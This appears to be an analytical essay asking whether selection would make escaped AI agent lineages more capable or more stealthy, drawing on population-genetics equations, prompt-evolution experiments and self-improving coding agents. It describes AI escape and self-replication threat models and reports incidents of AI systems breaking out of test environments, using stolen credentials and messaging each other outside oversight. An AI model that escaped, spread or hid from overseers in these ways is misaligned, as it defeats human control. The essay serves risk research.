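# Capability growth or stealth: what selection for survival would favour in AI lineages in the wild

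## Two predictions about AI lineages outside human control

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that aid survival and reproduction become more common over generations. It can act on anything that makes copies of itself with inherited differences. AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a computer over many steps, may come to fit that description. Such an agent can in principle copy its own files to another machine, and the copy may differ from the original. An agent and its descendants, which inherit its weights, prompts, code or files, form a lineage. A lineage is in the wild if it runs on resources that no developer or owner has knowingly assigned to it and no human chooses which copies continue.

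Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans, and evolutionary biologists have since joined the discussion. There is disagreement about how AI lineages outside human control would evolve. One prediction is that they would become better at tasks of every kind, much as AI systems do when developers keep the versions that score highest on standard tests. The other is that concealment, low use of computing power and a narrow ability to exploit other people's machines would spread, while general ability would stay about the same.

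### A hundred generations of two variants

Suppose an agent escapes from the company that runs it, and its copies come in two variants. The learning variant takes whatever computing power it can reach and uses part of it to learn new skills, which it saves in its files. The quiet variant uses little computing power, does one thing to keep itself running, and rarely attracts notice. Which variant is common after a hundred generations?

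Let a generation be a fixed interval, say a week. In that time each copy makes *b* new copies on average, and then a share *d* of all copies disappears, because somebody deletes them or the machine under them shuts down. The variant's numbers multiply each week by

*w* = (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*),

which is its fitness: its expected contribution to the later population, through its copying rate and its removal rate.

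As an invented example, suppose each learning copy makes one new copy a week and 45% of the total then disappears, so its fitness is *w* = 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. A quiet copy makes a new one only every four weeks, but weekly losses are 8%, so *w* = 1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15. If the two variants start in equal numbers, the quiet one outnumbers the learning one by about 85 to 1 after a hundred weeks. But if the learning variant's skills help it avoid a few removals, cutting its weekly losses from 45% to 40%, its fitness rises to 1.20 and it outnumbers the quiet variant by about 70 to 1 after the same period.

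So a shift of five percentage points in one rate reverses the outcome. Skill at tasks and modest use of resources matter only to the extent that they raise *b* or lower *d*. This is selection for persistence, in which the population changes because some variants last and copy themselves longer than others.

### What a copy can inherit

A language-model agent has four main parts. The base model is the trained language model, a large file of numbers called weights. The prompt is the standing text that describes the model's job. The code around the model passes its output to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and feeds the results back. Memory files hold notes that the agent writes as it works and reads later.

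An agent's parts differ in how easily they change between parent and copy. Prompts, code and notes are short texts that the agent can rewrite in seconds, and the next copy inherits the edits. Weights are normally copied exactly, and changing them purposefully takes further training. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model, takes less computation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of all these parts, from prompts and memory to adapters and merged models. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

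Many agents rent a base model over the internet instead of running their own. A copy of such an agent inherits the means of access but not the model's weights. When the provider puts a better model at the same address, every copy improves at once without having evolved. Borrowed capability is the ability a lineage gains by switching to a better base model made by others, and any measurement of evolution has to subtract it.

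Not every heritable part can change safely. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes the effects of random changes to its blueprint. Damage to the core that does the building and copying leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but changes to an extra module that isn't needed for copying pass to all descendants. In an agent, the routine that finds a new machine and installs the files there corresponds to the core. An edit that breaks this routine ends that branch of the lineage, while an edit to the notes on some other subject can be inherited indefinitely.

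### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements: members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and variants reproduce at different rates. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that language models already meet all three. Whether escaped agents meet them depends on the requirement.

Variation arises easily. Two copies that have worked for a week on different machines have different notes, and an agent that can edit its own prompt will eventually do so. But an agent that duplicates its files exactly and never alters them may fill a million machines without producing any variation for selection to act on.

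Heredity is strong for files and possible for weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats AI models that learn from other models' output as biological generations. A simple learner trained on its parent's output exactly reproduced the Wright–Fisher process, the textbook account of how variants rise and fall by chance in a population of limited size. In the paper's tests on language models, merging specialised parents produced offspring that outperformed every parent. Inheritance through weights therefore follows known rules, but a human researcher arranged each retraining and merger.

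Differential reproduction is the hardest condition to establish for escaped agents. Copies would certainly last for different lengths of time, but much of the difference would come from where they happened to land. A copy on a forgotten server may run for years whatever its notes contain, and its descendants would not inherit that luck. Lewontin's condition holds only where an inherited difference causes the difference in survival. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, an advantage decides the outcome when it is well above one divided by the number of individuals. In the first set of invented numbers, the quiet variant has an advantage of 4.5% a week, so it would prevail fairly reliably among a thousand copies but could easily die out by chance among twenty.

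Neural networks can satisfy all three conditions at once. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained 1,000 small networks to copy their own genetic description, and the networks themselves made the copying errors. Over 6,000 generations the population adapted, and even its mutation rate evolved. Each network's number of offspring depended on its performance in a classification task that the experimenters had chosen.

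### Breeding and open selection

That last detail matters because which traits spread may depend on who or what sets the terms of survival. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The distinction goes back to Darwin, who began with plant and animal breeding and then argued that something similar happens without breeders.

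By this standard, bturtel's evidence that language models already evolve is evidence of breeding, because it consists of developers choosing which models to download, copy and modify based on price, speed and benchmark scores. Experiments in which evolutionary search improves prompts or learning rules are also evidence of breeding. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes such systems as products of developers, benchmarks and test environments, not as systems running loose on the internet.

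*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* states that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. bturtel replies to objections of this sort with the example of viruses, which cannot reproduce without a host and evolve faster than most cellular life. The two positions are compatible, because natural selection can act on a lineage that needs human hardware, but the process becomes breeding if humans choose which systems are copied.

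People would still shape selection in the wild. A security team that deletes every copy it finds affects the population like a predator or an antibiotic, because it removes some variants more often than others, though the team doesn't want any of them to thrive. A criminal who runs agents on a network of hijacked machines and keeps those that earn the most is selecting deliberately, as a breeder does.

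### Four traits that come apart

Four properties of an escaped AI can vary separately, but discussions tend to combine them into a picture of either a very large system that seizes data centres or a small one that hides.

General capability is the ability to do many unfamiliar tasks, measured on tasks that played no part in selection. Footprint is the compute, memory, traffic and money that a running copy uses. Stealth is a low chance, per unit of time, that someone notices and removes the copy, whatever its footprint. Narrowness means depending on only a few kinds of task and a few kinds of host to survive.

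Small size helps a program stay hidden only where somebody is watching for size. A large agent could occupy forty of a data centre's ten thousand processors and stay well hidden if the owner never reads the usage reports. A tiny program on a television box would be easy to notice if the picture flickered whenever it ran, and the owner would soon unplug the box.

A generally capable agent can still be narrow. It may have a very able base model but depend entirely on one kind of neglected account, and die out when the provider closes the gap. Another agent may be poor at mathematics, planning and programming yet broad, because it can run on almost any device it encounters. An agent can also do a great deal with a small footprint, for example if it takes up only a few kilobytes and pays for an occasional answer from a powerful model.

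A parasitic lineage lives on resources or functions that a host supplies, and harms the host by doing so. It could fit any of these profiles. Every lineage on hijacked machines is parasitic to some degree, but whether parasitism also leads to small, quiet and narrow agents is a separate empirical question.

### The wording of the predictions

Testing the two predictions requires a measurement that could contradict them. If investigators could randomly sample running copies from a wild population at the start, after ten generations and after a hundred, they would give each copy the same compute and time on tasks unlike those it performs in the wild. These might include proving theorems in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, writing programs in an invented language or planning a laboratory experiment. If the lineage had switched to a better base model made by others, the investigators would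 run its inherited prompt, code and notes on the ancestor's model instead. They would keep any weights the lineage had trained itself. They would also record how fast copies multiply and disappear, to check that the lineage had adapted at all.

The capability prediction is that, under selection for persistence in the wild, the general capability of the median running copy rises above the ancestor's and keeps rising as long as the population continues to adapt. The prediction is false if copies become better at surviving and multiplying while the median score on the foreign tasks stays level or falls.

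The stealth prediction is that, under the same selection, the median copy's removal rate and footprint will fall and it will depend on a narrower range of tasks and hosts, while its general capability will stay level or fall. The prediction is false if the median capability score rises, and partly false if the successful copies turn out to be large, conspicuous or able to run anywhere.

Both predictions would be false if small, conspicuous copies spread faster than anyone could delete them, because the population would show neither growth in general capability nor stealth. bturtel expects natural selection in escaped AIs to favour both intelligence and stealth, including low consumption and slow copying. If the median copy developed both traits, the capability prediction would be right, and the stealth prediction would be right about concealment but wrong about capability.

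The predictions as worded concern the median copy, with each running copy counted once, and the median can stay flat while the most capable copies improve. Suppose that, of 10,000 copies, 9,900 score 20 points out of 100, the same as their ancestor, and 100 score 80. The median is still 20 and the mean has risen only to 20.6, but the top hundred score four times as high as their ancestor. If each of them uses two hundred times the compute of an ordinary copy, together they use two thirds of the population's compute. Someone worried about what the population could do to a power grid will care about those hundred. A rise at the top needs a separate test, because the best of a large sample tends to beat the best of a small one by chance, so a growing population would show a rising maximum even without selection for ability.

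### Whether such a population exists

No public report up to early December 2026 documents a self-sustaining, evolving population of AI agents in the wild. In October, Sourbut (2026) classified the year's incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut describes full escape as still hypothetical but perhaps near.

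In the best-known case, in July 2026, an OpenAI system left its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had exchanged messages through a public wiki. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the computer scientist Vishal Misra objects that the agents were in a poorly secured environment and did what their training had rewarded. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who is far more worried, says an agent could move to hardware outside its developer's control and spread from there. Even a serious intrusion does not amount to evolution, which would require the system to leave descendants that differ in ways they pass on.

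Some ordinary malware also uses AI. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports on a program named CLOSEDQUORUM that consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before its next action. Such a program relies on models that others maintain. It would count as an evolving lineage only if its copies inherited changes that affected how long they lasted.

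AI models can copy themselves in the laboratory. On one test, the end-to-end success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) accept that self-copying of this kind "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate even how near the danger is.

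The lack of reports is strong evidence against a large population of conspicuous copies, because agents that ran up large bills or slowed down their hosts would probably have drawn attention by now. It is much weaker evidence against a few thousand inconspicuous copies on neglected devices, since the stealth prediction is that such copies would escape notice. For cheap household devices, there is a second reason for doubt that doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported in October that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer still made mistakes when linking the steps of replication from end to end. In the copying test itself, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes, the model directing the process ran on a separate server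 because the emulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, so this second reason may not hold for much longer.

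## How selection changes traits it does not reward directly

"Survival of the fittest" does not imply that AI lineages will become more capable or stealthier, because fitness depends only on how fast copies multiply and disappear. Even a stealthier variant can be less fit if staying unnoticed means making far fewer copies.

Average capability can rise because capability helps copies last longer or multiply faster. It can also rise or fall without itself affecting survival, if copies inherit it together with another trait that affects survival. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest animals usually gets animals with longer legs as well, even without selecting for leg length. Biologists call this a correlated response, and two equations help calculate its size.

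### The Price equation

The theorist George Price found a way to divide any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines of algebra. Rearranged slightly, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is anything measurable about a copy, such as its score on unfamiliar tasks, and *z̄* is the average over all copies. Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A copy's fitness is *w*, and the average fitness is *w̄*.

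Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* is the selection term. The covariance is positive if high-scoring copies tend to have high fitness, negative if they tend to have low fitness, and zero if score and fitness are unrelated. E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄* is the transmission term. For each copy, Δ*z* is the difference between its score and the average score of its descendants. The term averages these differences over the population, giving more weight to copies with more descendants.

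Suppose the learning and quiet variants from the earlier example, with weekly fitnesses of 1.10 and 1.15, start in equal numbers and score 60 and 40 on a test with no maximum score. The learning copies are 10 points above the average score and 0.025 below the average fitness, while the quiet copies are 10 points below and 0.025 above, so the covariance between score and fitness is −0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.125 gives a selection term of −0.22 points a week.

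Now suppose the learning copies gain one point a week from the skills they save, and their descendants inherit the gain. The transmission term is then +0.49. The average score rises by 0.27 points in the first week, even though selection works against the capable copies. The rise doesn't last, because each week a smaller share of the copies learn. The average peaks at about 52 after fourteen weeks and falls to 41 by the hundredth week.

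Frank stresses that the transmission term covers everything outside selection, including lightning strikes and new sources of food. For an AI lineage, it would cover learning, careless edits that damage a prompt, and all borrowed capability. If a provider's new model raises every copy's score by ten points, the transmission term is +10 and the selection term is unaffected.

The equation describes averages, but the two predictions concern the median copy. Since *z* can be any measurement, it can equal 1 for a copy that outscores the original ancestor and 0 for any other copy. The average of *z* is then the share of copies that outscore the ancestor, and the median copy outscores the ancestor once that share passes one half.

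*A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat, 2023) uses a version of the Price equation in which the selection term is the product of a trait's variance, the slope of fitness against the trait, and the trait's heritability, which measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. Each matches one of Lewontin's three conditions, and if any of them is zero, selection does not change the trait. The luck of landing on a forgotten server, for example, has a heritability close to zero, so it does not spread however much it helps a copy survive.

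The biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank replies that much useful mathematics is also true by definition, and that the equation is valuable because it separates selection from everything else. He accepts that its abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. This limitation matters for AI lineages because a covariance measured this month may have the opposite sign next year, after defenders or providers have changed their habits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that even average fitness need not rise in systems that design their own successors.

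### Separating capability from the traits inherited with it

A negative covariance between capability and fitness gives the same selection term whatever its cause. Capability might harm a copy directly, or it might be harmless, even useful, but common among copies that attract their hosts' attention by using a lot of compute.

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists the standard way of separating such explanations. The equation for predicting the response is

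Δ**z̄** = **Gβ**.

The change in the traits equals the table of inherited variation multiplied by the strength of selection on each trait. Δ**z̄** is now a list of changes, one for each trait. **β** lists the selection gradients, each of which is the change in relative fitness when one trait increases by one unit and all the other measured traits stay the same. **G** is a square table with each trait's inherited variance on the diagonal and the inherited covariances elsewhere. A covariance is large when copies that inherit a lot of one trait also tend to inherit a lot of another.

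For two traits, capability (*c*) and compute use (*u*), the equation becomes

change in capability = *G*cc × *β*c + *G*cu × *β*u

change in compute use = *G*cu × *β*c + *G*uu × *β*u.

*G*cc × *β*c is the direct response of capability, due to its own effect on fitness. *G*cu × *β*u is the correlated response, due to selection on compute use. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies the same split to the flowers of a field mustard, separating the traits that pollinators select from those that change only because they are genetically correlated with selected traits.

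Suppose that every difference between copies is inherited, and that capability and compute use are measured in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.8, since agents that work longer tend to get better answers. Their covariance *G*cu is then also 0.8. The table shows the changes over one generation for three invented pairs of gradients.

| Selection on capability | Selection on compute use | Change in capability | Change in compute use |
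|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.34 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A gradient of −0.5 on compute use means that a copy of average capability that uses one standard deviation more compute than usual has about half the average fitness. Even if capability itself makes no difference to survival, average capability falls by 0.4 standard deviations in a single generation because it is correlated with compute use. The capability prediction fails here, and the stealth prediction is right about both capability and footprint. An investigator who saw only that the capable copies had gone might wrongly conclude that capability itself had reduced their chances of survival.

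If the gradients are instead 0.5 on capability and −0.2 on compute use, both traits increase. Direct selection raises capability by 0.5, and the correlation with compute use lowers it by 0.16, for a net rise of 0.34. The same correlation makes compute use rise by 0.2 even though selection opposes it. The capability prediction holds for that generation, and the stealth prediction is wrong about both capability and footprint.

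The third pair produces something like what bturtel expects, more capability on less compute. At a correlation of 0.8, this happens only if neither pressure is more than 1.25 times as strong as the other. The change is also slow, since each trait moves by 0.1, compared with 0.5 if there were no correlation. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* makes a similar comparison for mammals by setting the covariance between body mass and shinbone length to zero and recalculating how far each would have changed.

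So which side is right depends on whether capability's direct contribution to survival exceeds the pressure against compute use multiplied by the correlation between capability and compute use, assumed here to be 0.8. Nobody has measured either selection pressure for AI agents in the wild.

The equation covers only the traits that somebody has measured (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). If capable copies are also better hidden and nobody measures how well they hide, the calculation will count the survival benefit of hiding as a benefit of capability. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* shows that the equation also relies on normally distributed inherited values. A population of two sharply different variants, such as the learning and quiet agents, does not have that distribution.

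We also can't apply the same **G** indefinitely. At −0.4 standard deviations per generation, capability would fall by 40 standard deviations in a hundred generations, but the variation would run out long before that. In AI agents, **G** might also change abruptly. An agent that stores its worked answers can reuse them with almost no compute, so its descendants would combine high capability with low compute use, and the correlation of 0.8 between the two would weaken as they spread.

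### An experiment with bankrupt agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues reported a correlated response in language-model agents. Each run had a population of twenty agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each time.

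All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. The original prompt introduced an AI assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and asked for a numeric answer. The researchers produced variants by having the same model rewrite prompts, with instructions to vary the structure, constraints or framing. The twenty founders of each run started from rewritten versions of the original.

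Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt, and gave the new prompt to a new agent with 1,000 units.

In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units and writing was free. In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The neutral condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts learned the payment rules or the results, and the agents had no memory, so none of them could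 have planned a strategy.

| | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Average removals per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

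In the token condition, as in the worked example, selection acted on compute use alone. Accuracy collapsed even though it had no effect on an agent's balance. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78 within the accuracy, token and neutral conditions. Because the correlation was similar under every payment rule, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the model and not to selection. A model that is not allowed to write out its working has to guess at a ten-digit product.

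The evolved prompts show the mechanism. Late in the accuracy condition, they included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step". Late in the token condition, they included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory".

The neutral condition roughly measures Price's transmission term, because removal and copying there did not depend on performance. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, apparently because models tend to make prompts more elaborate when they rewrite them, and elaborate prompts lead to longer working. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, and some of it may be chance. Even so, part of the improvement in the accuracy condition probably came from the rewriting and not from the fines. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy condition than in the neutral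 condition, but final token use was not.

Subtracting the neutral rise from the other results would be too simple, because the neutral condition replaced nearly three times as many agents per round as the accuracy condition, so its prompts were rewritten more. The token condition allows a fairer comparison because its turnover was almost the same as the neutral condition's. Its accuracy finished 57 percentage points below the neutral level, so selection probably lowered accuracy by much more than the fall from 37% to 10% suggests.

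The lineage counts show how strong selection was. In eight of the ten token runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. But the neutral runs also lost about two thirds of their founding lineages by chance, so losing most lineages in a population of twenty is not evidence that the survivors were better at anything.

The token-condition agents had not finished adapting either. On average they used 160 units per answer and earned 100, so a typical agent's balance was still falling when the experiment ended.

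### How much the market resembles the wild

In the token condition, wrong answers earned as much as correct ones, so the experimenters had set the selection gradient on accuracy to zero. The collapse followed from that and the correlation. In the wild, an escaped agent that makes a mistake while installing a copy of itself fails to produce the copy. Tasks on which survival depends therefore carry a penalty for errors, similar to the 500-unit fine.

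As a follow-up, Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, and their figures allow a rough guess at the result. The careful agents that evolved under fines write 283 more tokens per answer than silent ones and make 0.84 fewer errors. If a token costs one unit, careful agents do better whenever the fine for an error is above about 337 units, so they would outlast silent ones at the experiment's fine of 500. The stealth prediction requires most errors to carry a small penalty relative to the price of compute, and the capability prediction requires the opposite.

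The base model was the same throughout, so the silent agents had lost none of their underlying ability. Any of them would probably have scored about 94% with a careful agent's prompt. A single rewrite of the prompt could reverse the decline, unlike the loss of a faculty that took many generations to evolve. The decline would still count against the capability prediction, which concerns what copies can do with the prompts they have inherited. An order to write nothing would presumably also hurt an agent on unfamiliar problems, but the experiment tested only five-digit arithmetic, so it offers little direct evidence about general capability.

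Stealth played no part in the experiment because the agents had no owners to hide from. Writing more increased an agent's bill but did not make discovery more likely, so low token use here corresponds to a small footprint rather than to stealth.

The agents did not compete directly, because they never met, traded or took anything from one another. Pilgrim and colleagues kept them apart to rule out collusion and strategy. In the wild, two lineages might compete for the same machine, and keeping another agent out could then matter more than being accurate or using few resources.

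The experiment is also closer to breeding than the word "market" implies, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and chose parents from the five most profitable agents. They decided what would count as success, but they did not set a target for the prompts themselves, whereas Promptbreeder improves prompts against a chosen test score. The result shows that inherited prompts can carry a correlated response in language-model agents within 25 rounds. It cannot show which traits would be rewarded in the wild, or how strongly.

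### Survival without copying

An escaped agent might last for years without copying itself. In a population of such agents, *b* = 0 and fitness reduces to *w* = 1 − *d*, so the population can only shrink, but its composition can still change. Suppose 5,000 agents face a 10% chance of removal each week and another 5,000 face a 2% chance. After a year, about 21 of the vulnerable agents and 1,750 of the durable ones remain, so the durable agents have gone from half the population to 99%.

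Biologists disagree about whether this is natural selection. Much of the argument concerns the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. Gaia has no offspring, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, proposes extending those conditions to count differences in persistence as well as reproduction, and to treat an entity's resemblance to its earlier self as inheritance. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that survival alone can be genuine selection, provided there is a population whose members differ. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, consider the label unimportant. They think it is almost a tautology that survivors have what it takes to survive, and that the idea explains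 something only if the survivors also change.

Whether survival alone can produce anything complicated matters more for AI lineages. Hermida and Okasha think survival alone can maintain a trait or make it more common, but cannot explain how the trait arose. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a school class admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. The exam explains why the class is full of musical children, but not how any of them became musical. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes the same point about biospheres. Filtering leaves the persistent ones, but gives none of them a tendency to acquire properties that help them persist.

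Copying helps a population accumulate improvements. Suppose a skill requires several improvements in sequence, and each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance per week of making the next one. In the first week, about ten agents make the first improvement. If nobody copies, the second improvement has to occur in one of those ten, which has about a 1% chance of happening each week. But if the ten multiply until they fill the population, about ten of their descendants will make the second improvement within a week. Bourrat accordingly accepts that persistence can lead to complex structures, provided that the survivors grow to replace what has been lost.

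This makes stealth more likely than capability growth wherever copying is rare. Low compute use and long periods of inactivity may each need only one edit, or may be present from the start, and filtering is enough to make them common. A skill that takes many steps to develop would seldom appear. This argument is weaker for abilities the base model already has, since a single prompt change can bring them out.

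Unlike a rock or a molecule, a single copy of an agent can change a great deal while it exists. An agent that tries several versions of a routine and keeps whichever works contains a small population of routines, with selection among them. Bourrat shows that the Price equation can be nested in this way, so that part of what counts as transmission among whole entities is selection among their parts. A long-lived agent could therefore acquire complex skills without having descendants. However, it would choose which routines to keep by its own test of what works, and that test might have little to do with avoiding removal.

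Even things that leave no offspring can spread. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit, A and B, that arise from their surroundings, as molecules might form in the pores of a rock. No unit has a parent, and an extinction wipes out all units at regular intervals. In the first simulations, B initially formed at twice the rate of A, but each A unit altered its surroundings in a way that made A units more likely to form there. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after only two extinctions.

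In another version, each B unit lasted twice as long as an A unit, and A began at one of a hundred connected sites. During an extinction, each unit had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring site instead of disappearing. A was in the majority across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost entirely displaced B after 35. But when both types altered their surroundings and A did so twice as effectively, A's advantage balanced B's longer life and both remained. Papale and colleagues included only two types and no mutation, so they showed how an existing trait can spread without reproduction, but not how a complex one could arise.

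Escaped agents could leave lasting changes of this sort. If one wrote instructions into shared documents and other people's agents later followed them, those agents would start to behave like the escaped agent without descending from it. Deleting every running copy of the escaped agent would leave the instructions in place. A count of lineages would not include this form of spread.

Whole lineages can also persist or die out, and survival at this level may favour those that can cope with a wider range of conditions. Doolittle gives the example of a mutation that makes bacterial cells vary in the temperature they prefer. The mutation is a disadvantage in a vessel kept at a constant temperature, but if the temperature starts to fluctuate, the clone with the mutation outlasts the uniform ones because some of its cells suit each new condition. By analogy, a lineage whose copies can run on several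 kinds of host might outlast one that is perfectly adapted to a single kind of neglected account, even if it grows more slowly while such accounts remain open. That would count against the stealth prediction that lineages will come to depend on a narrower range of hosts.

Evidence for such an effect would be hard to get, because there may be very few lineages to compare. Hermida and Okasha liken the survival of a single entity to one toss of a possibly biased coin. If it lands heads, nobody can tell whether the bias was responsible. Similarly, if only one AI lineage were left after a provider closed a gap, nobody could tell whether its breadth had saved it or it had simply had copies in the right place.

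## Evolution by benchmark score, and what changes when survival is the score

In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy rose when errors cost money and collapsed when only words cost money. In a longer series of experiments, researchers have let agents reproduce according to their scores on ability tests, and the agents have become more able, sometimes by a wide margin. These experiments are a large part of why the capability prediction is plausible.

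An early example, *Promptbreeder* (2023), evolved prompts for arithmetic and common-sense problems, along with the instructions a language model used to rewrite those prompts. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) evolved whole agents written as code. A "meta-agent", which did not itself change, wrote new agents, tested them on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) and used the results to write better ones.

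### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the separate meta-agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system, the DGM, evolves coding agents that edit their own code, so a better programmer should also be better at producing its successor. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, whereas the DGM tests each change.

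A run begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats four steps until it has made 80 new agents.

1. **Choice of parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working children. High scores help and having many children hurts. An untried agent that solves 20% of tasks has a weight of 0.047, almost the same as the 0.05 of an agent that solves 50% and already has nine working children.
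2. **Self-edit.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the benchmark's official tests, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code to create a child.
3. **Test.** The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more on SWE-bench or 40 more on Polyglot, and the best SWE-bench agents go on to 200 in total.
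4. **Return to the archive.** The system keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. It discards the rest, which on SWE-bench came to nearly half of all children.

SWE-bench consists of real faults reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part missing to find out which parts of the design mattered.

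| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent writes every new version | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

Without the archive, the agents made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Most of the useful changes were practical. The original editing tool could only overwrite whole files, and a descendant replaced it with one that could change a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and asked a model to choose the best.

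The Polyglot figures in the table come from the sample of tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller than the one in the table.

The gains carried over to some new conditions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the run, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with the starting agent's 20%, and its lead over the starting agent on Polyglot shrank to little more than one percentage point with either of two Claude models. All these tests involved programming, so they are weak evidence about general capability.

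One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so most of the money went to measuring the agents' ability.

### Successors and their results

Later systems reach much higher scores, partly because they start with better models. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), from 2025, chooses parents by the results of all their descendants, not just their own. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that rule and gives each agent more evidence to use when editing itself. An agent may compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage.

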